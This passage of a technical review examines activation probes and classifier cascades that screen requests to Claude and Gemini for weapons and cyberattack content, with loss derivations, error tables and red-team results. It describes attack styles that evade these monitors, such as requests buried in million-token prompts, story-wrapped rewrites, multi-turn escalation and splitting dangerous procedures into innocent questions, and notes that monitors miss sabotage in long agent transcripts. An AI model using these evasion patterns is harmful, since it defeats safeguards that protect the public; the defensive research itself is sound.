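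All of these results come from attacks aimed at other systems, not at the probes. The human testers had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the probes, which read a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating. The study is good evidence about how averaging compares with local scoring on a fixed set of prompts, but weak evidence about how safe any of the systems would be in use.

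### One label for an entire exchange

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues presented Anthropic's next system, Constitutional Classifiers++. It classifies the user's input and the model's answer together, because an answer can look innocent without the request. It also has to classify the answer while the model is writing it, because the system cannot take back harmful text once it has reached the user.

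Each training exchange has one label, which doesn't mark where the harm begins. Suppose two exchanges open with the same 500 harmless tokens, but only the first turns harmful, so the first is labeled 1 and the second 0. If the probe is trained to predict the label at every token, the identical activations in the two openings have opposite labels. The combined loss at each of those tokens is −log p − log(1 − p), where p is the probe's score, and it is lowest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the probe to give a harmless opening a 50% score, and a monitor that acts as soon as one score is too high could flag harmless exchanges.

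Sharma, Tong and colleagues had encountered the same problem in their separate classifiers. As part of their solution, they used the highest probability so far as the prediction at each token. This matches the monitor's use, where one high score is enough to stop the answer. But only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights, which can make training unstable, so they started with ordinary token-by-token training and gradually moved to the running maximum.

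For the probe, Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two other ways. With M = 16, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At each token, join the activations from all layers into one vector ψ_t and compute the logit, which is the score before the sigmoid: z_t = w·ψ_t + b.
2. Average the logits of the current token and the 15 before it: z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.
3. Compute the usual cross-entropy loss at every position from σ(z̄_t) and the label of the exchange.
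4. Weight each position's loss by w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ), with τ = 1, and add up the weighted losses.

The averaging in step 2 makes a false alarm from a single token much less likely. If one token has a logit of +5 and its 15 neighbours have −1, the average is (5 − 15)/16 = −0.63, or a probability of 35%. If eight tokens have +5 and eight have −1, the average is +2, or 88%. Unlike the 2025 EMA, this rule averages logits, which have no upper limit, so a single token can still cause a false alarm. A token with a logit of +31 among the same 15 neighbours would bring the average to +1.

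The weights in step 4 solve the problem of the harmless opening. Take an exchange with just three positions, whose smoothed logits are −4 at the opening, 0 in the middle and +3 at the end:

| Position | Smoothed logit | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −4 | 0.1% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0 | 4.7% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| End | +3 | 95.2% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
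| Plain average | | | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.08 | 2.93 |

If the exchange is harmful, a plain average penalises the probe heavily for its low score at the opening, even though that score was right. The weighted loss gives the opening almost no weight, so it stays low because the probe detected the harm at the end. If the exchange is harmless, the confident false alarm at the end gets nearly all the weight, and the loss is more than twice the plain average. Training therefore concentrates on the worst false alarm in each harmless exchange, which is the one that would have interrupted the answer.

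Weighting by the absolute size of the logit would not work, because it would give the opening in the example more weight than the end and so penalize the probe for confidently classifying harmless text as harmless.

Step 4 resembles the softmax pooling that McKenzie and colleagues tested, but they used the weights to combine token scores into one score per text. Here the probe makes a prediction at every position, and the weights only set how much each prediction's error counts in training, so they don't need to be computed at run time. The system also replaces the 16-token window with an exponential average of the logits, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16.

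### Testing each part

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4, using about a quarter of the data available for their exchange classifiers. More data did not improve the probe. They tested the classifiers on about 7,000 attacks, exchanges in which human testers who had not contributed to the training data sought information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and measured the share of attacks it failed to flag.

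A probe trained with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting let the most attacks through. Either change helped by itself, and the two together worked best. The combination also beat the first generation's running maximum and the gradual version of that maximum. Both changes are probably needed because softmax weighting emphasizes the highest-scoring position. Without smoothing, that position can be one odd token, and in a harmful exchange training would reward the probe for scoring it highly. With smoothing, training rewards a high score over a 16-token passage instead. Among window sizes from 1 to 64 tokens, about 16 worked best.

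Reading every layer also helped. The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read every second or every fourth layer missed more. The published comparison doesn't include a single-layer probe, the usual design elsewhere, so it doesn't measure the difference between reading one layer and reading all of them.

Joining the layers keeps the probe linear, because the score w·ψ_t is the sum of one score per layer, w₁·x_{t,1} + w₂·x_{t,2} + … + w_L·x_{t,L}, with all the weights trained together. The probe can still detect things that no single layer shows clearly. For example, if the weights for layer 20 are the exact opposite of those for layer 21, their scores add up to a score for the difference between the two layers, which is what layer 21 added to the residual stream. It is not known whether the probe in Claude uses this.

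The finished probe let fewer attacks through than a very small dedicated classifier and nearly matched a larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the dedicated classifiers. Setting every threshold on WildChat equalises the false alarm rate on general chat, but biologists and chemists may still see more false alarms from the probe. The attack figures slightly overstate how well all the classifiers work, because a flag at any point in the answer counted as a successful defence, even if the harmful part had already appeared.

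Guan and colleagues used answers from an open model to measure how early the alarm comes. Among the harmful answers that each probe detected, the rolling-means probe raised the alarm after a median of 14% of the answer. The plain-mean probe took 29%, because an average over everything written so far reacts more slowly. Qwen3Guard, a separate classifier built for streaming, took only 3%. It also detected slightly more harmful answers than the rolling-means probe (94.8% against 91.3%), but it falsely flagged 5.8% of safe answers, compared with 1.7% for the rolling-means probe.

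### Technical words still set it off

Smoothing over 16 tokens does little to prevent false alarms when a harmless sentence is full of virology terms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained this way still raise false alarms over sensitive terms in benign contexts. The team, which includes several people from Anthropic, attributes these false alarms to the training objective, which still lets a few high-scoring passages decide the verdict, because the original training data already contained plenty of harmless scientific text.

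They replaced the softmax weighting with the average of the eight highest smoothed logits and trained the probe on that number. For harmless exchanges, they also penalized large variation among the higher smoothed logits, which discourages sharp peaks. Applying the same penalty to harmful exchanges made detection worse, because real evidence of harm may be spread over several passages.

They tested the method on open models with eight to nine billion parameters and, in further experiments, on larger ones. In the biological tests, the baseline's ordinary AUROC was already 0.974, and the new objective removed 31% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, raising it to about 0.982. The detection rate at an FPR of 1% rose by about 36% relative to the baseline, so a small change in AUROC again corresponded to a large change at a practical threshold. On the chemical-weapons tests, the gain in log-space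 AUROC over the smoothed softmax probe was 1.6 to 7.9 points, depending on the model.

He and colleagues attribute the gain to the new rule requiring several windows to support a harmful verdict. This explanation is less convincing than the gain itself, because the windows start at every token. Neighbouring windows therefore share 15 of their 16 tokens, and one extreme token raises the average of all 16 windows that contain it. Those windows can fill all of the top eight places, and for an isolated spike the average of the top eight then equals the maximum. The gain may come more from the penalty on peaks, or from the change from many weighted losses to a single one.

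The advantage also depends on the task. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, the new method improved on the smoothed softmax probe by only 0.3 to 1.1 points and trailed the best older design by up to 1.4 points. Those conversations average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in the weapons data, which leaves less room for an isolated passage to mislead a probe. Another possible reason, according to He and colleagues, is the looser definition of high stakes.

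### A probe and a classifier together

Combining a probe with a separate classifier can be worthwhile even if the classifier is better, as long as they fail on different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues checked this by ranking the attacks by each classifier's score and comparing the rankings. The probe's ranking matched the small dedicated classifier's less closely than an even smaller dedicated classifier's did, although all three were trained on similar data. A plausible reason is that the dedicated classifiers use only the text, while the probe uses the main model's internal representation of it.

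Averaging the logits of the probe and the small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of all the combinations, clearly lower than either one alone. Pairing the two dedicated classifiers helped only modestly and took more compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixing weights on the test attacks themselves, which normally makes results look better than they are. But an equal mix was already close to the best for the probe and the small classifier, so choosing the weights this way can't have mattered much for that pair.

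They then ran the classifier only on exchanges that the probe found suspicious. On the test data, this cascade let fewer attacks through than running the small classifier on everything, and it used a hundredth of the compute. Results on live traffic were less favourable, since the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier.

The production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. For an escalated exchange, the final score is

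z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The classifier can outweigh the probe, but only if its logit is far enough in the opposite direction. If the probe's logit is +2, a classifier logit of −2 gives a result of +0.2, while −4 gives −0.7.

### Cheaper, and probably no weaker

Cunningham and colleagues compared the production system with three predecessors. The numbers of serious vulnerabilities are calculated from their published rates and query counts. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions and an automated grader rated each of those answers at least half as good as an unguarded model's.

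| System | Compute overhead (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One large exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two dedicated classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe (production) | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

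The abstract in the conference proceedings reports a 40-fold reduction in compute and a refusal rate of 0.05% for the production system. The reduction is relative to the large exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four designs. Relative to the first generation, it is about 29-fold. The cascade without a probe, a different design, reduced compute 5.4-fold relative to the exchange classifier and refused 0.036% of queries. Anthropic puts the production system's overhead at roughly 1% of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

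The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the original classifiers to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt first generation, which refused 0.073% of live queries. The large exchange classifier and the cascade of two dedicated classifiers both refused fewer queries than the production system. The probe mainly reduced compute, to an eighth of what the cascade of dedicated classifiers used, while slightly increasing refusals.

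Over about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the production system, the testers found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got adequate answers to all eight questions. This was the lowest discovery rate of the four systems, but one discovery is weak evidence of a difference. If the production system were as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, testers would find an average of 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 48% of the time. At the first generation's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison is rough because these calculations treat the discoveries as independent and some of the test questions and rewards changed between campaigns.

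Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal representations than over its output. The campaign doesn't test this claim directly, since the testers faced the probe and the classifier together. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, against one of the paper's earlier systems, but the experts needed automated tools and considerable effort.

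## Gemini: pooling over prompts of up to a million tokens

The weapons exchanges that He and colleagues tested average about 3,000 tokens. Gemini accepts prompts about 300 times as long, so a user can place one request for help with a cyberattack among several complete codebases. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect such requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained mostly on short prompts, because training on long ones takes a lot of compute. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to a million tokens, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks.

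### Short prompts in training, long ones in the test

According to the published counts, the training set contains 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks. The team also collected "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. Hard negatives are important in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

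To build a long prompt, the team took a short request, had Gemini recall public code repositories on a related subject, and filled almost the whole context window with code from those repositories. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks have fewer than 10,000. In a long attack, the harmful request comes before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The test therefore covers a compact request added to long stretches of code, but not an attack whose parts are scattered through the prompt.

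The team chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data, which contained neither long prompts nor conversations. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. False alarms on ordinary traffic had the largest weight because real attacks are rare.

The same weighting is supposed to give each design a single test error, but applying the stated weights to the published error rates gives different totals. For the probe the team selected, the total is about 4.2% instead of 2.64%. The published totals are still useful as a rough ranking, but the separate error rates are more informative.

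### Why attention fades with length

In attention pooling, a token's weight depends on its relevance compared with the total for the whole text. Suppose that k tokens have a relevance number, or attention logit, that is Δ higher than that of n others. Together the k tokens get this share of the weight:

share = k e^Δ / (k e^Δ + n)

With Δ = 6, each relevant token counts as much as 403 others. Twenty relevant tokens get 89% of the weight among 1,000 others, but only 0.9% among 900,000. If the relevant tokens have an evidence value of +5 and the others −1, the text scores 4.3 in the first case and −0.95 in the second, compared with −1 for a harmless text.

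Plain averaging would give the 20 tokens only 0.002% of the weight in the long prompt, so attention is a large improvement, but it still gives them far too little. For the tokens to keep 89% of the weight among 900,000 others, the gap would have to grow from 6 to 12.8, because n is 900 times larger and ln 900 is 6.8. Training on short prompts does little to widen the gap that far, since a gap of 6 already gives the right answer on those prompts.

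A lemma in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) shows that this fading is unavoidable if the relevance numbers stay within fixed bounds, because the softmax weight of every token then shrinks towards zero as the input grows. The paper is about attention inside language models, but the same mathematics applies to an attention probe.

Changing the softmax can prevent the fading. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. If k tokens are far enough above the rest, each keeps a weight of 1/k however long the text is. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) studies language models searching very large collections of documents. It considers a gentler change, which multiplies the relevance numbers by s·log N, where N is the length and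 s is a tuned constant. If s is chosen to make this factor 1 at 1,000 tokens, the gap of 6 becomes 11.9 at 900,000 tokens, and the 20 tokens keep about 77% of the weight.

These remedies keep a weighted average over the whole text. Kramár and colleagues instead gave up that average.

### MultiMax and rolling attention

Both of their new designs, like their attention probe, first send each activation x_t through a small neural network with two layers of width 100. The result is a shorter vector y_t for each token. The MultiMax probe then scores every token with several heads, each of which has its own value vector v_h, and adds up the highest score from each head:

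f = Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t)

There is no query vector and no averaging, and different heads can take their maxima from tokens hundreds of thousands of positions apart.

The drawback is that each head's maximum tends to rise with the length of the text, even in harmless code, and summing the heads adds these increases together. If a longer text raises each maximum by 0.5, the total for ten heads rises by 5.

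The second design is the maximum of rolling attention means, or rolling attention for short. It uses attention only within a window of w = 10 tokens. For the window that ends at token t, head h computes

r_{h,t} = Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) (v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j), with j running from t − 9 to t

The probe keeps each head's highest window value and adds up the ten heads:

f = Σ_h max_t r_{h,t}

A relevant token now shares the weight with nine others instead of 900,000. With a gap of 6, it gets 98% of the weight in its window, regardless of the prompt's length.

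Averaging within the window dampens a single high score, as in a plain rolling mean, unless the query vector favours that token. Suppose a harmless token has an evidence value of +5 and its nine neighbours each have −1. If the query vector gives the harmless token an attention score 6 higher than its neighbours, the window still scores 4.9. A single token can therefore cause a false alarm only if both the query vector and the value vector give it a high score, whereas in MultiMax a high score from the value vector is enough.

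### What the designs caught and missed

Some of the designs in the table use one pooling rule in training and another at test time. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically searches for better programs, found a probe that also relies on maxima. The language models at the bottom of the table classify the prompt by following written instructions.

| Design | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Published test error |
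|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear, exponential moving average (EMA) | 13.55% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 7.76% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.14% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax at test | 43.97% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
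| Rolling attention in training, MultiMax at test | 1.85% | 1.73% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve | 1.72% | 4.76% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.42% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.41% | 3.71% |

The linear mean and plain attention probes fail on long prompts, as expected from the arithmetic, though they missed only 13.69% and 9.98% of short attacks, respectively. In the figures Kramár and colleagues report, the attention probe missed nearly nine in ten attacks in long prompts and flagged none of the harmless long prompts, which contradicts their description of its weakness there as too many false alarms.

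Switching from the mean to Anthropic's EMA rule at test time reduced the share of attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%, but about one in seven harmless long prompts set off an alarm. The Gemini version averages raw scores instead of sigmoid outputs, so it lacks the cap that kept a single token from triggering Anthropic's version.

MultiMax with ten heads flagged fewer harmless long prompts than EMA, but with twenty heads it flagged most of them. In the rolling probes that use MultiMax at test time, going from ten heads to twenty raised the share of harmless long prompts flagged from 1.85% to 6.53%. Both increases are consistent with the heads' maxima drifting upwards together, although results for these designs also vary a lot between training runs.

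The effect of swapping the pooling rule after training depended on how the probe was trained. A probe trained with ordinary attention flagged 44% of harmless long prompts when it was switched to MultiMax at test time, while a probe trained with rolling attention still worked well after the same swap. This is probably because rolling training already penalises local peaks in harmless text, whereas ordinary attention training penalises a peak only in proportion to its weight in the whole text.

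The team chose rolling attention for its later experiments. A version that used MultiMax at test time had slightly lower error but much greater uncertainty. When the team resampled its training runs, rolling attention beat plain attention more than 99.6% of the time but beat AlphaEvolve only 51% of the time. These results support looking for local peaks but don't establish which method of doing so is best.

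The long attack set is also smaller than the 1,718 test prompts in the paper's list of datasets, because the team excluded requests that matched its training data. The miss rates of the probes trained without long prompts all correspond to whole numbers out of 231, so the set apparently contained 231 attacks, of which the selected probe missed seven (3.03%). The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1.5% to 6%. The difference between 87.88% and 3.03% is far too large to be chance, but 3.03% and 4.76% differ by only four attacks.

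Kramár and colleagues write that rolling attention with MultiMax at test time outperforms all the language models, but Flash and Pro both have lower errors in the main table. Under an earlier weighting, which counted missed attacks with a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Plain attention tied with Pro under that weighting even though it missed 92.21% of the long attacks. A developer who looked only at the combined error could easily have deployed plain attention.

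### The same designs on other tasks

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, tested MultiMax on a simpler problem of the same kind. They inserted text containing personal data into half of a set of documents, cut every document to 2,048 tokens, and trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to detect the insertion. MultiMax classified all 100 test documents correctly, while an MLP probe on the average activation classified 72% correctly despite having about 20 times as many parameters. The MLP probe used the last layer and MultiMax used a middle one, so pooling may not account for the whole difference.

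Zhang and colleagues' own method also scored 100%, with only 8,200 trainable parameters. It uses a small module, included in many recent models, that guesses the next few tokens so that the main model can check several at once. The method appends a learned vector to the text, runs the module on it, and gives the output to a linear classifier. The module has already processed the text to guess tokens, so the method adds little computation.

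On a harder task, detecting user requests that contradict the developer's instructions, MultiMax led by two to three points on Qwen3.5-9B, and the new method led by one point on the smallest Qwen model. With 300 test examples, a rate near 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither lead is convincing. The appended vector gathers information through softmax attention, so its signal may also fade on much longer texts.

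He et al. trained a version of rolling attention to detect biological-weapons requests and found that it did much worse when the harmless text was also about biology. When most of the harmless text was ordinary chat, it had a log-space AUROC of 93.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of conversations that were all about biology, only some of which broke the rules, it scored 19.6%, compared with 53.5% for softmax pooling and 68.3% for their own method, which averages the eight highest-scoring windows.

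Local peaks apparently separate biology from other subjects much better than they separate dangerous from legitimate biology. The Gemini long-prompt test doesn't measure the second distinction, because its harmless long prompts are ordinary programming requests. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of the short hard negatives, which do measure it, about ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. Even with their own method, He and colleagues found too many false alarms in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

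### Paying for long training data

The attention probe trained on long prompts has the lowest test error in the table, 2.38%. It has the same form as the one that missed 87.88% of long attacks, so the form isn't the limiting factor. Training on suitable examples can apparently make the gap in relevance large enough for prompts of this length.

Training a probe on long prompts is difficult because their activations take up so much memory. Gemini's dimensions are not public, but if an activation has 4,096 entries of two bytes each, a 900,000-token prompt produces about 7.4 gigabytes of activations at a single layer. The activations from a few thousand such prompts don't fit in the memory of the processors that train the probe, so the system has to load them in parts repeatedly. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

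AlphaEvolve's probe reached 2.53% and rolling attention 2.64% without long training data, so better pooling gave most of the benefit of training on long prompts with a fraction of the resources. The exact comparison is uncertain because the long-trained probe's error rates don't work out to whole numbers of prompts in the same long-prompt test sets. The team probably tested it on different prompts.

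The extra computation needed to train on long texts may be acceptable for one final probe, since running the probe takes no more computation than before, but it would be prohibitive for an automated search over thousands of designs. Training on long texts is also less useful when the texts a probe monitors resemble its training texts. On 12 open datasets without a major shift between the two, ordinary attention was already among the best designs.

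### Updating the score one token at a time

An attention probe computes each token's relevance s_t = q·y_t and evidence v_t = v·y_t only once, because its query vector q never changes. This holds even though each new token changes the weights of all earlier ones. Attention inside a language model needs more computation per token as the text gets longer, because each new token has its own query, which must be compared with every earlier token.

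For each head, Kramár and colleagues keep the current weighted average A and the sum Z of all the terms e^s so far. When the next token arrives, the probe takes these steps:

1. It adds the new term to the sum: Z_new = Z + e^s.
2. It computes the new token's share of the weight: β = e^s / Z_new.
3. It moves the average towards the new evidence by that share: A_new = A + β(v − A).

Suppose the first token has s = 0 and v = −1, which gives Z = 1 and A = −1. The second has s = 3 and v = 5, so Z rises to 21.1, β is 0.953, and the average A rises to 4.72. If the third token has the same s and v as the first, β is 0.045 and A falls to 4.46. Computing the weighted average over all three tokens at once gives the same result.

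In practice, the probe stores the logarithm of Z, because e^s can exceed the largest number a computer can represent. Each head stores only two numbers, and total computation grows in proportion to the text's length. MultiMax stores only one running maximum per head. Rolling attention stores the last ten pairs of relevance and evidence, plus the highest window score so far.

The update also shows how a token's influence shrinks when more tokens precede it. A token with s = 6 that arrives after 900,000 tokens with s = 0 has β = 403 / 900,403, or 0.04%, so it barely moves the average, however strong its evidence. If the same token arrives after 20 tokens with s = 0, β is 95%.

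### Conversations and jailbreaks

No design did best everywhere. The next table gives the results for conversations and disguised attacks. The harmless conversations are hard negatives that stay on the topic of cybersecurity without turning malicious. The known jailbreaks apply publicly available tricks to short attacks. For the rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro embedded the harmful request in a story.

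| Design | Harmless conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 8.20% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Linear, EMA | 75.41% | 5.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention | 3.28% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 4.92% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 3.28% | 30.50% | 5.17% | 44.78% |
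| Attention in training, MultiMax at test | 70.49% | 2.70% | 0.8% | 3.94% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 11.48% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Rolling attention in training, MultiMax at test | 11.48% | 22.01% | 3.58% | 22.97% |
| AlphaEvolve | 6.56% | 32.05% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.67% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The probe trained with attention and tested with MultiMax missed the fewest attacks in all three attack columns, but it flagged 70% of harmless conversations and 44% of harmless long prompts. The plain attention probe had the fewest false alarms on long prompts but missed most of the long attacks. AlphaEvolve's final probe had the fewest false alarms on ordinary short prompts but missed almost five times as many known jailbreaks as the selected probe.

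In the multi-turn columns, the designs that missed fewer attacks generally flagged more harmless conversations. Each design has only one threshold, so we can't tell from the table which would miss the fewest attacks at the same FPR. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 13.11% of harmless conversations and missed 20.85% of attacks, very close to the rolling probe with MultiMax at test time. The false positive rates appear to come from only 61 harmless conversations, so one extra flag adds 1.6 percentage points.

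The rewritten attacks were hard for most of the probes. To check that the rewriting hadn't removed the harm, the team had an automated grader compare Gemini's answers with those of a version without safety training. An earlier version of the attack let the attacking model learn from up to ten attempts, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt independently, so an attacker needs nothing more sophisticated than several tries.

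The probes' difficulty with conversations may come more from the training examples than from pooling. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) examined how three open models with seven to nine billion parameters represent harmfulness as an attack unfolds. The attacks came from three automated systems: Crescendo, which escalates gradually; ActorAttack, which approaches the subject through a network of fictional characters; and X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and carry out the attack.

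For each system, the researchers took activations at the last token of the user's message and subtracted the average for harmless conversations from the average for harmful ones. They then tested how well the resulting direction separated new conversations. The directions worked better in middle and late turns than in early ones, and better when the model received the full conversation than when it received only the latest message. The activations in even a short window at the end of a conversation can therefore contain evidence from earlier turns, because the model has already combined the information.

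Each direction generally worked best on attacks from the system that supplied its training data. Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most alike, and transfer to or from X-Teaming was weaker. The 41 synthetic attacks therefore look like very limited training data for the Gemini probes, especially if they all follow a similar pattern. However, Husieva and Alvarez's harmless test topics include why Napoleon invaded Russia and where to find the Hollywood Walk of Fame, which are much easier to tell from harmful requests than legitimate security work is.

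*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes separate classifiers trained on far more conversations, 98,626 in total, about half of them jailbreaks. Some of the jailbreaks begin innocently and become harmful over 6 to 34 turns. Others split a dangerous procedure into separate questions about ingredients, conditions and purification, none of which looks dangerous alone. A local maximum detects these split requests only if the model's later activations reflect the questions' combined purpose.

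Probes can also measure how activations change between turns. *NeuroFilter* (2026) applies linear probes to these changes to detect requests that an attacker has split into harmless-looking pieces. Accuracy exceeded 80% after three turns on six open models, and the best results exceeded 90%. These results suggest that the changes contain a useful signal, but accuracy doesn't measure how many attacks the probe would catch at an FPR of 1% or less.

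### Asking a language model about the middle

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two make different mistakes. Both missed 8.58% of short attacks, but the probe missed fewer known jailbreaks and Flash missed far fewer rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues combined them in their two-threshold cascade, which uses Flash only when the probe's score falls between the thresholds.

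One way to choose the thresholds is to put them at equal distances on either side of the probe's normal threshold. But the probe may be more reliable at one end than at the other, so the team let them vary separately:

1. Sort the prompts by probe score and start by sending all of them to Flash.
2. From the low end, calculate how much the weighted error changes if the probe accepts the k lowest-scoring prompts without asking Flash.
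3. From the high end, do the same for prompts that the probe would flag by itself.
4. Save calls to Flash at whichever end adds less error per call saved.

The error can fall at first, and sending more prompts to Flash doesn't always help, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. A system could split its traffic between two good settings, but an attacker could then resubmit a prompt until it reached the more lenient one. The setting with the lowest error can be used without splitting traffic.

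The best cascade had a lower test error than the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending it about 2% of prompts if those prompts are of average length. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every budget.

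The 95% confidence intervals are wide, and most of them overlap, so the cascade's advantage in accuracy is uncertain. The team chose the plotted thresholds on the test data, which makes a cascade look somewhat better than it would in use. The probe's intervals reflect only differences between training runs, and Flash's reflect only the limited number of test prompts. The reduction in cost is much more certain, because it follows from how few prompts reach Flash.

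A language model in the second stage can also miss more attacks when the input is long. In the Gemini test, Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones, while Flash and Pro missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones. But those long attacks contain an explicit request near text that is plainly code. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger gave frontier models the harder task of finding a subtly dangerous action in a coding agent's transcript. The models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, missed these actions more often as the transcripts grew. According to a post about the paper, even obvious attacks became much harder to detect in the middle of a long transcript, and none of the three monitors caught them all. More reasoning usually helped the monitors catch more attacks, but it makes each call to the second stage more expensive.

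## Seeds, regularisation, class balance and automated search

Two probes of the same design can make different mistakes because training starts from random weights. A small performance gap between two designs could therefore come from the random seed, which sets those weights. It could also come from the penalty on large weights, the mix of harmful and harmless examples, or the effort a team put into tuning each design.

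### A hundred training runs per design

Kramár and colleagues trained each of their Gemini probes with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation error, and reported its test error. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points, though the median reduction across designs was only 0.3 points. They put the gap between the best design and the linear probe with mean pooling at 3.9 points and concluded that developers should work on the design before they put much effort into choosing seeds.

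| Design | Typical seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention (selected) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Rolling attention with 20 heads, MultiMax at test | 7.6% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Linear, mean | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, EMA | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

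The two designs in the table that use MultiMax at test time account for about 70% of the total reduction, which is why the average is much higher than the median. The mean-pooled linear probe hardly varied.

One seed of ordinary attention had a test error of 1.8%, lower than the chosen seed of any design. It probably did well because it happened to cope with long prompts, but the validation data contained none, so nobody could have picked it without looking at the test data. Some of the advantage of the newer designs is therefore reliability, because a typical run works without a lucky seed.

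Seeds seem to matter most when the test data differ from the training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers, using three seeds that also changed the data split. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the AUROC across seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. When the probes were transferred to another dataset, it was about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.28, so one run per design isn't enough to tell which is better.

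A confidence interval for the best of 100 seeds is also hard to calculate. The usual bootstrap draws 100 results from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and selects the best one each time. The original best seed appears in 63% of these draws, so the selected result barely changes. Kramár and colleagues instead fitted a smooth distribution to the seeds' validation and test errors and drew 20,000 new sets of seeds from it.

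Rounding errors cause much less variation. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models and then changed the number format and how many texts the model processed at once. For probes reading the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 points. For probes reading the model as it wrote, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mostly because rounding had led the model to write different words. Repeating the training with the same seed gave exactly the same accuracy, but Khatri didn't test other seeds.

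### A linear baseline that lost to logistic regression

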